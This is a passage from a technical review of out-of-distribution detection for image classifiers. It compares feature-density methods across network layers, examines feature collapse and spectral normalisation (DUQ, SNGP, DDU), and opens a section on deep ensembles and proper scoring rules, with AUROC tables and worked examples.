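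Dividing by the largest training density can also fail in many dimensions. In a Gaussian with 512 independent dimensions, the log density of typical points has a standard deviation of 16, or a factor of about nine million in the density. With that much variation, almost every familiar image would have s near 0 and get a uniform prediction too. Bui and Liu's histograms show high values of s for familiar test images, so their fitted flow avoids this problem, but another density model might not.

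### Why the layer matters

The density of an activation depends on the coordinates used to measure it. If an activation x is always positive and has density exp(−x), its density is 0.90 at x = 0.1 and 0.37 at x = 1, so the first value looks more typical. The logarithm of x has density x exp(−x), which is 0.09 at the first value and 0.37 at the second, so the order reverses even though the logarithm loses no information. Each layer of a network also changes the coordinates, so different layers can rank the same images differently even if every density is fitted perfectly.

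Järve and colleagues worked out when a density gives the best possible ranking. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, the optimal score is the ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar one. If unfamiliar activations are spread evenly over the region that familiar ones occupy, the numerator is constant, and ranking by low familiar density is optimal. A good layer therefore spreads unfamiliar images roughly evenly. Checking this in advance requires knowing which unfamiliar images will arrive.

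Postels and colleagues approached the choice through entropy. They argued that a layer can discard information about the image but cannot add any, so that

H(x) ≥ H(z₀) ≥ … ≥ H(z_last)

where H is the entropy, x the image and z₀ to z_last the hidden layers in order. They inferred that densities at shallow layers should react to almost any change in the image, and those at deep layers mainly to changes that affect the classification. The inequality holds for the entropy of a discrete variable. They applied it to differential entropy, the version for continuous variables, for which it fails in general. Simply doubling every activation raises the differential entropy by log 2 per dimension. The argument is therefore a reason to expect a trend, and the case for it rests on their experiments.

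### Densities at four depths

They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and fitted a mixture of five Gaussians to the activations of each predicted class. For layers with more than 512 activations, they first reduced these to 512 with PCA. They compared this method with an ensemble of ten networks of the same design, where each input's score was how much the members disagreed. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over five training runs. Layer 1 is the first convolution, layers 9 and 19 are sums at the end of residual blocks, and layer 34 holds the ten logits.

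| Trained on | Unfamiliar or altered images | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| SVHN | STL-10 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.912 | 0.982 |
| SVHN | Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.903 | 0.992 |
| SVHN | Rotated 90° | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.689 | 0.918 | 0.957 |
| SVHN | Horizontal flip | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.501 |
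| SVHN | Vertical flip | 0.506 | 0.520 | 0.551 | 0.708 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.736 | 0.723 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.790 | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.651 | 0.806 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotated 90° | 0.553 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.757 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-10 | Horizontal flip | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vertical flip | 0.519 | 0.513 | 0.537 | 0.714 | 0.789 |

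No layer is best in every test. The first convolution detects noise perfectly but barely reacts to rotation, which Postels and colleagues attribute to its low-level features. The logits show the opposite pattern. With SVHN as the training set, detection of CIFAR-10 photographs gets steadily worse with depth. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the three shallower layers fail completely on SVHN, and only the logits give a useful ranking. Their score of 0.736 is no real improvement on the ensemble's 0.723, given standard deviations of 0.055 and 0.048 over the five runs.

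The STL-10 row for CIFAR-10 needs careful interpretation because STL-10 is also a set of object photographs, and nine of its ten classes occur in CIFAR-10. A low AUROC at the logits may mean that the network treats an STL-10 truck like a CIFAR-10 truck, which is desirable if the aim is to find new classes.

Postels and colleagues also tested a fully connected network with 100 units per hidden layer on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST). OMNIGLOT contains handwritten characters from many alphabets. Layers 1 to 10 cover the four hidden layers and exclude the logits.

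| Trained on | Unfamiliar or altered images | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.975 | 0.922 | 0.855 | 0.811 | 0.896 |
| MNIST | OMNIGLOT | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.892 | 0.893 | 0.979 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.903 | 0.841 | 0.785 |
| MNIST | Rotated 90° | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.950 | 0.935 | 0.965 |
| MNIST | Horizontal flip | 0.902 | 0.907 | 0.883 | 0.864 | 0.905 |
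| MNIST | Vertical flip | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.851 | 0.830 | 0.881 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.962 |
| FashionMNIST | OMNIGLOT | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.960 | 0.967 | 0.960 |
| FashionMNIST | Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.971 | 0.930 | 0.840 |
| FashionMNIST | Rotated 90° | 0.884 | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.670 |
| FashionMNIST | Horizontal flip | 0.719 | 0.696 | 0.701 | 0.693 | 0.657 |
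| FashionMNIST | Vertical flip | 0.898 | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.845 |

In this network the first layer is usually the best or close to it, and it also detects rotation. Each of its units takes the whole image as input, whereas a unit in a first convolutional layer takes only a small patch.

Besides aiming for high AUROC, they argued that epistemic uncertainty should rise when the network's accuracy falls. They tested this by rotating digits in steps of 20° and adding increasing noise to images of house numbers. Densities from shallow layers flagged altered images sooner. Uncertainty scores from deep-layer densities rose more slowly, much like those from the ensemble and from Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction with randomly chosen units switched off. A shallow layer is therefore suited to detecting any change in the input, and a deep one to detecting when the classifier is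 likely to fail.

Deep layers can also lose all evidence that an image is unfamiliar if the network gives it activations typical of familiar images, which is known as feature collapse. Postels and colleagues tried to retain more information by training a second network to reconstruct the image from a hidden layer and adding the reconstruction error to the loss. This raised the AUROC without a noticeable loss of accuracy. But they had no clear way to choose the weight of the added term, because different weights gave nearly the same accuracy on altered images and very different AUROCs.

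In their largest test, they fitted the density to 256 activations just before the logits of a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. On Fishyscapes, a benchmark of unexpected objects on roads, the density had a false-positive rate of 24% at a 95% detection rate, compared with 38% for Monte Carlo dropout. Its average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, was only 3.1%, compared with 9.8% for dropout. Most of the objects had low densities, but so did many ordinary parts of the scenes. They had tuned the mixture on validation images that contained unexpected objects.

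### Why a shallow density can reverse the ranking

An AUROC of 0.042 means that in about 96% of pairs, the house number had a higher density than the CIFAR-10 photograph, even though the density was fitted to CIFAR-10. Postels and colleagues linked this to a known problem with generative models, which learn the density of raw pixels. According to Järve and colleagues, such models often assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, because low-level statistics shared by many datasets dominate the result. They add that in a high-dimensional space, the region of highest density may contain no data.

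This can happen, for example, if the activations of familiar photographs follow a Gaussian in 100 dimensions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each, and those of house numbers have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The photographs then lie about 10 units from the centre and the house numbers about 5. The photographs' density is highest at the centre, so the log density of a typical house number is higher than that of a typical photograph by (100 − 25)/2 = 37.5. In almost every pair of a photograph and a house number, the photograph therefore has the lower density and is wrongly ranked as more unusual.

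If we fit the density to the house numbers instead, the squared Mahalanobis distance is about 100 for house numbers and about 400 for photographs. The log density of the photographs is then lower by 150, and the AUROC is close to 1. This matches the asymmetry in the ResNet-18 results. It is also plausible for these datasets, since a cropped house number usually has large smooth areas, while CIFAR-10 images range from plain skies to dense foliage.

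Reversing the sign of the score would turn 0.042 into 0.958, but it would also turn the 0.790 for STL-10 into 0.210 and the perfect result for noise into 0. A more general remedy is to flag both unusually high and unusually low densities. In the calculation above, familiar squared distances vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 14, so a value of 25 stands out. Lee and colleagues instead combined scores from several layers, but Postels and colleagues point out that weighting the layers required a logistic regression trained on unfamiliar examples.

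### Normalised features and the residual

Several recent methods still use the penultimate-layer features but measure them differently. One change is to divide each feature vector by its length before fitting the means and the shared covariance. The Mahalanobis distance then depends only on the vector's direction, and a few very long vectors cannot distort the covariance.

In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) compared this variant, which they call MDS++, with the plain distance and with their own method on two networks trained on CIFAR-100 and three trained on ImageNet. For each network, they averaged the AUROC over eight unfamiliar datasets.

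| Network and training set | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.663 | 0.811 | 0.821 |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 0.775 | 0.809 | 0.808 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.636 | 0.825 | 0.867 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.843 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.879 | 0.893 | 0.907 |
| Average | 0.745 | 0.836 | 0.849 |

For ImageNet they fitted the statistics to only about 13 training images per class, which may disadvantage the plain distance. But normalisation also raised the AUROC of ResNet-18 by 0.148 on CIFAR-100, where they used the whole training set. However, a normalised score, like the logit ratio of Taha and colleagues, cannot detect an abnormally long vector.

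CORE splits the features z into two perpendicular parts. If w is the weight vector that the last layer uses for the predicted class, these are

z∥ = (z · w / ‖w‖²) w and z⊥ = z − z∥

CORE splits an image's feature vector into a part parallel to the predicted class's weight vector, w, and a perpendicular residual, which has no effect on that class's logit. For each class, CORE stores the average direction of the residuals of that class's training images. A new image's membership score is the cosine of the angle between its residual and the stored direction for its predicted class. For example, if w = (2, 0), the feature vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) both give a logit of 6. Their residuals are (0, 4) and (0, −4), so if the stored direction is (0, 1), their membership scores are 1 and −1.

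The confidence score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. CORE standardises the confidence and membership scores using their means and standard deviations on familiar data, then adds them. Confidence alone averaged 0.806 and membership alone 0.813, so most of the gain comes from combining them.

The residual in CORE still affects the logits of the other classes, so Yang and colleagues go too far in describing it as everything that the classifier discards. They infer from this description that the membership and confidence scores fail almost independently, which is also too strong, since the scores had correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 in the two cases that they plotted. Adding the scores can miss an image when only one is abnormal, contrary to their argument, because a membership score two standard deviations below average cancels out a confidence score two above.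 A soft minimum, which is closer to their description, averaged 0.838. CORE also has trouble with very similar classes. For CIFAR-10 images shown to the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, its AUROC was 0.774, below the 0.792 of the confidence score alone.

### Densities from latent diffusion models

Järve and colleagues asked whether densities over features fail in the same way as densities over raw pixels, expecting that they would not. They fitted a diffusion model to the penultimate features of ResNet-18 so that a crude density model would not confound the answer. The model learns to remove Gaussian noise from corrupted vectors, and its noise predictions also give the direction in which the density rises most steeply. These directions define a smooth path from each feature vector to a point in a standard Gaussian. The density at the end of the path and the stretching of space along it give log p(z),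 as in a normalising flow.

They compared this density with simpler ones fitted to the same features. Each cell gives the AUROC for near unfamiliar datasets, then for far ones. The single Gaussian has a diagonal covariance matrix.

| Density model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.873, 0.917 | 0.762, 0.794 | 0.522, 0.638 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.629, 0.648 | 0.636, 0.751 | 0.649, 0.658 |
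| Single Gaussian | 0.692, 0.754 | 0.705, 0.672 | 0.709, 0.772 |
| Kernel density | 0.596, 0.608 | 0.553, 0.553 | 0.507, 0.508 |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model is much better than the simpler densities and close to the best established detectors, which reached 0.906 on near and 0.935 on far datasets. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it is close to chance on near datasets and worse than a single Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect their model was too small or undertrained for 200 classes. Flexibility alone does not explain these results, because the mixture is also worse than the single Gaussian in five of the six comparisons.

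Their most consistent score on ImageNet-200 comes from conditioning the diffusion model on each of the classifier's five most likely classes, measuring its error in predicting the noise, and applying a softmax to the negative errors. This score reached 0.809 on near and 0.857 on far datasets. It compares classes with one another, so it is closer in form to the class posterior than to the marginal density p(z).

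## When unfamiliar inputs produce familiar activations

Every method in the previous section scores an image by its activations alone, so none can overcome feature collapse, in which an unfamiliar image gets the same activations as a familiar one. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) attribute feature collapse to the training objective. A classifier can discard much of the information in its inputs and still do well on the training data, and changes in the discarded information then don't affect the activations.

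### A variable that the network discards

Suppose that each input has two variables, x₁ and x₂, that the label depends only on x₁, and that the network learns the single feature z = x₁. We can use the density from the earlier one-dimensional example for z, with class means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 1. The inputs (2, 0) and (2, 100) then have the same log density, −1.6, even if x₂ never went above 1 in training. A mixture, a kernel density or a normalising flow could not distinguish them either, because each receives only z = 2.

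Test accuracy doesn't show whether unfamiliar inputs produce familiar activations, because a network can classify familiar inputs correctly either way. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) demonstrates this with networks that perform equally well on a toy dataset, although only some of them have collapsed features. Pearce and colleagues froze the last-layer weights of a small digit classifier in several arrangements. Accuracy stayed between 99.2% and 99.6%, but the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing from the softmax scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.99.

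Whether an ensemble would flag (2, 100) as unfamiliar depends on why x₂ didn't help predict the label in training. If x₂ varied without affecting the label, training pushes its weight towards zero in every member. Each member then gives the same output for (2, 100) as for (2, 0), and the members agree with one another. If x₂ was always 0 in training, the gradient for its weight is also always 0, so the weight keeps its random starting value. For example, two members might have logits of 2x₁ + 0.05x₂ and 2x₁ − 0.05x₂ for the first class, with the other class's logit fixed at 0. Both give the first class a probability of 0.98 at (2, 0), but at (2, 100) they give 0.9999 and 0.27. They disagree only because their weights on x₂ are not zero, and weight decay, which shrinks unused weights during training, would remove the disagreement.

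Mukhoti and colleagues observed such agreement between ensemble members on Two Moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points. The predictive entropy of three networks was high only along the boundary between the classes, and was low even far from the data. They attribute this to the data being so simple that all members generalise in the same way.

### A bound on distances from both sides

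The usual remedy is a feature extractor f that roughly preserves distances between inputs. Formally, it should satisfy a bi-Lipschitz bound for all inputs x and x′:

K_L ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x − x′‖

The lower bound, with K_L above zero, keeps the features of different inputs apart. In the toy case, (2, 0) and (2, 100) violate this bound because they are 100 units apart but have the same feature. With K_L = 0.1, their features would have to be at least 10 units apart. The upper bound prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. With K_U = 3, changing an input by 0.1 moves its features by at most 0.3.

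How much protection this gives depends on the ratio of the two constants. If neighbouring training inputs are 1 unit apart, their features can be up to K_U apart. An unfamiliar input r units from every training input is only guaranteed to have features at least r K_L from theirs. If K_U is ten times K_L, an input must be more than 10 units from every training input to guarantee that its features are more than K_U from theirs.

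The upper bound alone doesn't prevent collapse, since z = x₁ satisfies it with K_U = 1. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* argues that a small upper constant increases collapse, because the function's outputs concentrate around their mean. But collapse requires some distances to shrink much more than others. Halving every feature also halves the constant, yet a density refitted to the halved features ranks all inputs in the same order as before.

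For ordinary image classifiers, the lower bound cannot hold for every input. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, which ResNet-18 reduces to 512 features, and any continuous function from 3,072 dimensions to 512 must give some different inputs the same output. The bound can hold at best on a smaller set of inputs, such as natural images.

It also depends on how one measures the distance between inputs. The common choice is the Euclidean distance between pixel values, which Postels, Segu and colleagues do not consider meaningful for images. By this measure, shifting a finely textured photograph by two pixels can change it more than replacing a small object in it.

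### Spectral normalisation and gradient penalties

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Spectral normalisation estimates this value during training and scales the matrix down if it exceeds a chosen coefficient. The estimate usually comes from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, and one step per training update is enough in practice. Spectral normalisation limits stretching, so by itself it provides only the upper bound. For example, the matrix (1 0), which produces z = x₁, has a spectral norm of 1 and passes unchanged even though it discards x₂.

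The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes h(x) = x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most a factor α below 1, it cannot cancel the difference between two inputs completely:

(1 − α) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α) ‖x − x′‖

The left side follows because a block can shrink the distance between x and x′ by at most the distance between g(x) and g(x′). The factors multiply across a stack of blocks (*Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy*, 2024). With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the overall bounds are 0.001 and 58. If every block halves x₂, the input (2, 100) ends up at about (2, 0.1), almost the same as (2, 0). The guarantee is therefore weak in a deep network even when all its conditions hold.

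In practice they usually do not hold. Mukhoti and colleagues chose a coefficient of 3 by cross-validation, and *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty estimation, uses 6. Any value of 1 or more permits g(x) = −x, which cancels the input. Batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations during training, can also break the bound. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) reports that these layers can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in trained ResNets, and extends spectral normalisation to them. Spectral normalisation therefore encourages these networks to preserve distances but does not guarantee that they will.

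A gradient penalty adds a term to the loss that grows when the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input is longer or shorter than a target length. It acts only at the inputs where training evaluates it, whereas a limit on the weights applies everywhere. It also slows training, which has to differentiate through a gradient. A network can also meet the target length while losing information along some input directions. In the toy case, the gradient of z = x₁ is (1, 0), which has length 1, so a penalty with a target of 1 is zero even though the network has discarded x₂.

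*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) avoids both approximations by using a network whose design fixes the two constants. The network was tested as the feature extractor of DUQ, one of the detectors described next. After training on images of clothing, this version of DUQ was better than the ordinary one at detecting digits and letters as unfamiliar.

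### DUQ, SNGP and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Two methods from 2020 combine a constrained feature extractor with a new output layer. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) constrains the extractor with a gradient penalty and represents each class by a centre in feature space. Its confidence decays exponentially with the distance to the nearest centre. Mukhoti and colleagues note that an ambiguous image lies between two centres and far from both, so DUQ gives it low confidence, just as it does an unfamiliar image. Neither they nor Postels, Segu and colleagues could get DUQ to converge on CIFAR-100. Postels, Segu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images per class, which makes the class centres very noisy.

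SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) uses spectral normalisation and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* gives the variance of its logits as

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΨᵀΨ + I)⁻¹ φ(x), where φ(x) = cos(W f(x) + b)

W and b are random and stay fixed, and the rows of Ψ are the vectors φ for the training images. When φ(x) has length 1, the variance is 1 if φ(x) is perpendicular to every training vector, but only 1/100 if it equals the vectors of 99 training images and is perpendicular to the rest. SNGP can give an unfamiliar image a high variance only if f(x) differs from the features of familiar images, which is why it uses spectral normalisation.

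Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, compared 17 methods on 13 tabular datasets with synthetic targets, for which they could compute the true uncertainty. SNGP was one of the two methods that came closest to it. This result may not carry over to photographs, because tables have far fewer variables than images and distances between rows are easier to interpret. Wizgall and colleagues also note that even perfect estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not guarantee good detection of unfamiliar inputs.

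Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) is the method that Mukhoti and colleagues proposed after asking whether DUQ and SNGP need their special output layers at all. It keeps the ordinary softmax classifier and works as follows:

1. Train a residual network with spectral normalisation and the usual loss.
2. Pass the training images through it once more and fit one Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to the features of each class. This is Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA).
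3. For a new image, compute the marginal density of its features. If it is low, treat the image as unfamiliar and disregard the class probabilities.
4. If the density is high, use the softmax entropy to decide whether the image is clear or ambiguous.

Because the two measures are separate, temperature scaling can calibrate the softmax without changing the density. Mukhoti and colleagues also made two small changes to the network to retain more information. When a standard ResNet shrinks the image on its shortcut path, it keeps only one pixel from each 2 × 2 patch. They averaged all four pixels, and they replaced ReLU with a version that multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

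Lee and colleagues fitted their Gaussians to a network without such constraints. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that feature collapse may explain why Lee's detector had to alter its inputs, combine several layers and use unfamiliar examples for tuning.

### Dirty-MNIST

The earlier experiment with ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing used a dataset called Dirty-MNIST. Mukhoti and colleagues created the ambiguous digits with a generative model that encodes each digit as a short vector. They mixed the vectors of two digits and decoded the result, then gave each image several labels sampled from an ensemble's predictions. The training set contains 60,000 of these images and the 60,000 ordinary MNIST digits.

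They trained three networks on it (LeNet, the deeper VGG-16, and a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation) and fitted a density to each network's features. Only the ResNet-18 has residual connections. The table gives the calibration error on familiar images and the AUROC for detecting clothing images from FashionMNIST.

| Network | Expected calibration error | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
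|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 2.2% | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 2.1% | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18, spectral normalisation | 2.3% | 0.830 | 0.999 |

The densities of clothing images overlapped with those of digits for LeNet and VGG-16, but hardly at all for ResNet-18. Mukhoti and colleagues reason that if an unfamiliar image had the same features as a familiar one, it would also have the same density, so separate densities rule out collapse. They acknowledge that different feature vectors can also have equal densities, so the overlap for LeNet and VGG-16 is consistent with collapse but does not prove it.

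The comparison also changes the architecture and the normalisation together, so identifying which of the two separated the densities would require a ResNet-18 without spectral normalisation. Clothing is also not a hard test for a digit classifier. In the previous section, a density over the first layer of a plain network with no constraint reached 0.975 on ordinary digits and the same clothing.

A second experiment tested whether the density confuses ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones. In active learning, a model repeatedly selects the images that a person should label next, and ambiguous images waste labels. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and added five at a time from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Selecting by DDU's density led to 70% accuracy with 240 labels. With softmax entropy, which favours ambiguous images, accuracy never rose above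 about 50%. SNGP, DUQ and the feature density of VGG-16 also did clearly worse than DDU.

They also checked whether the density behaves like a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which should fall with more training data. As the training set grew from 10% to 100% of CIFAR-10, the average log density of test images rose from −1,715 to −325, while their softmax entropy changed little (0.32 to 0.27). The density rose as expected, but these values come from separately trained networks, so part of the rise could reflect a change in feature scale.

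### The contribution of spectral normalisation

Other experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues do separate the effects of normalisation and architecture. They trained VGG-16 and the residual network Wide-ResNet-28-10, each with and without spectral normalisation, and averaged the AUROC of the feature density over 25 runs.

| Network and training set | Unfamiliar images | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
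| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.781 | 0.831 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.866 | 0.864 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.868 | 0.866 |
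| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.743 | 0.741 |

Spectral normalisation made almost no difference to VGG-16, as expected, because it provides a lower bound only when the network has residual connections. It helped the residual network noticeably in two of the five tests. The difference between the two architectures was usually larger than the effect of normalisation, so Mukhoti and colleagues infer that residual connections may matter more.

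That inference is uncertain, because Wide-ResNet is also a better classifier. When both networks are trained on CIFAR-10 without normalisation and tested on house numbers, Wide-ResNet beats VGG-16 by 0.068 using density and by 0.087 using softmax entropy. Because the advantage is at least as large with a score that doesn't use density, it is weak evidence about collapse. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) nevertheless reaches the same conclusion from separate experiments. It attributes most of the protection against collapse to residual connections, and finds that the two-sided constraint improves detection on simple tasks but not significantly on harder ones. It also finds that some features collapse completely even when the network has to reconstruct its input, the remedy that Postels, Blum and colleagues had tried.

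### Overlap, extrapolation and pretraining

Pearce and colleagues estimated how often collapse causes a detector to fail. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar images. Softmax entropy had an average AUROC of 0.884, and a Gaussian mixture over the penultimate features had 0.926. They attributed the 4.2-point difference to the softmax, which can be too confident on features unlike those seen in training and gives ambiguous familiar images low confidence. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points, up to a perfect score, to overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features.

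| Trained on | Lost to the softmax | Lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| FashionMNIST | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |

Overlap is the larger source of error for the three sets of photographs, and the softmax is the larger source for the two simpler sets. (The published table gives 0.7 for CIFAR-10 in the last column, but the mixture's AUROC of 0.893 implies 10.7.) The figures for overlap are upper estimates because they count every error of the mixture as overlap. A density that fits poorly, or that ranks smooth images as more typical than the training data, would raise these figures even without any collapse.

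Discarding information also helps a network detect unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues describe a deep network as a filter that removes everything except the features that distinguish its classes. Unfamiliar images usually lack these features, so their activations are small or combined in unusual ways, and softmax confidence drops. The researchers ran about 100 million random black-and-white patterns through a digit classifier, and the patterns with the highest confidence contained recognisable traces of digits. A network that preserved every distance between inputs would lose some of this filtering.

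They then repeated the measurement with an EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers or bean leaves. The density's average AUROC rounded to 1.000, so the overlap had almost vanished. This suggests that pretraining on varied images preserves features that a network trained only on a small dataset might discard. However, the network and datasets also changed, and the new task was easy, since softmax entropy alone reached 0.995, so the experiment does not show how much pretraining would help on CIFAR-100.

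If pretraining removes most of the overlap, spectral normalisation may no longer be necessary. Comparing the same large pretrained encoder with and without it would test this directly, but the recent work that still uses it does not answer the question. Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, combine it with GDA and multiply the logits by a rescaled density, much as Density-Softmax does. They rescale the logarithm of the density so that the lowest training value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which avoids the huge ratios that densities can have in many dimensions. They justify spectral normalisation only by the upper bound, which does not prevent collapse.

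### Density and errors on corrupted images

Even without collapse, the classifier may be right when the density is low. Postels, Segu and colleagues tested how well several scores separate wrong predictions from right ones as images deteriorate. They used corrupted CIFAR images, corrupted street photographs from Cityscapes, and street scenes from the CARLA driving simulator with a setting sun and increasing rain. In both sets of street scenes, the network labels every pixel. An AUROC of 1 here means that every wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than every right one. MIR is the density method with added reconstruction from Postels, Blum and colleagues.

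| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU density | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| MIR density | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |

DDU's density did worst on three of the four and was slightly worse than chance on CARLA. SNGP, which derives its uncertainty from its class predictions, beat softmax entropy on three and matched it on CARLA. Postels, Segu and colleagues explain that features contain much information that has no bearing on whether a prediction is right. If a feature extractor preserves distances, its features also change with darkness and rain, so the density drops even for pixels that the network still labels correctly.

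The test is a reason not to use the density to predict errors on altered images of known classes. It does not contradict the design of DDU, which uses the density only to recognise unfamiliar images and takes the class probabilities from the softmax. Another test used rotated digits and varied the strength of the constraints. Stronger regularisation clearly went with better separation of right and wrong answers only for MIR, not for DUQ, SNGP or DDU.

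## Disagreement among independently trained networks

A density over features can only reflect what one network has kept of an image. A deep ensemble compares the predictions of several networks, which may have kept different things. Apart from the optional adversarial step, the recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues is short:

1. Choose a proper scoring rule as the training loss.
2. Train M networks of the same design on the full training set, each from its own random starting weights and with the examples in its own random order. The recommended default is M = 5.
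3. Average the predicted probabilities, giving each network equal weight.

No member depends on another, so all of them can train at the same time on separate machines.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a predicted distribution a number once the true label is known. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of the prediction p when the labels actually follow the distribution q, with higher scores being better. The rule is proper if

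S(p, q) ≤ S(q, q) for every p, with equality only if p = q

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is another name for the negative log-likelihood. Its expected value splits into two terms:

−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p), where KL(q ‖ p) = Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ)

The entropy H(q) does not depend on the prediction. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative and is zero only if p = q. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the network predicts the true probabilities, so minus the cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule. If 70% of readers call a scrawl a 1 and the rest call it a 7, giving the 1 a probability of 70% has an expected loss of 0.61, and giving it 90% has an expected loss of 0.76. Scoring a prediction by the probability it gave to the correct class would be improper. The expected score would be 0.58 for predicting 70% and 0.70 for predicting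 100%, which rewards overconfidence.

A proper loss lets a single network learn how ambiguous familiar images are. But the loss is computed only on training examples, so it does not constrain a digit classifier's prediction for an image of a shoe. To detect such inputs, the recipe relies on disagreement among the ensemble's members.

### Why every member gets all the data

Ensembles of decision trees often use bagging, which trains each member on N examples drawn with replacement from a training set of N. The chance that a given example is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37% for large N, so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging is useful if training would otherwise find the same solution every time. Neural networks already reach different solutions from different starting weights, and they usually improve with more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found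 that bagging made their ensembles worse.

Choosing whether to use bagging involves a trade-off known from random forests. The upper bound on a forest's error depends on how accurate its trees are and how strongly their predictions correlate. Bagging lowers the correlation, but it also makes each member of the ensemble less accurate.

### Ensembles that predict numbers

For regression, each network has two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and treats the target y as a draw from the Gaussian that they define. The loss is again the negative log-likelihood:

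½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / 2σ²(x) + constant

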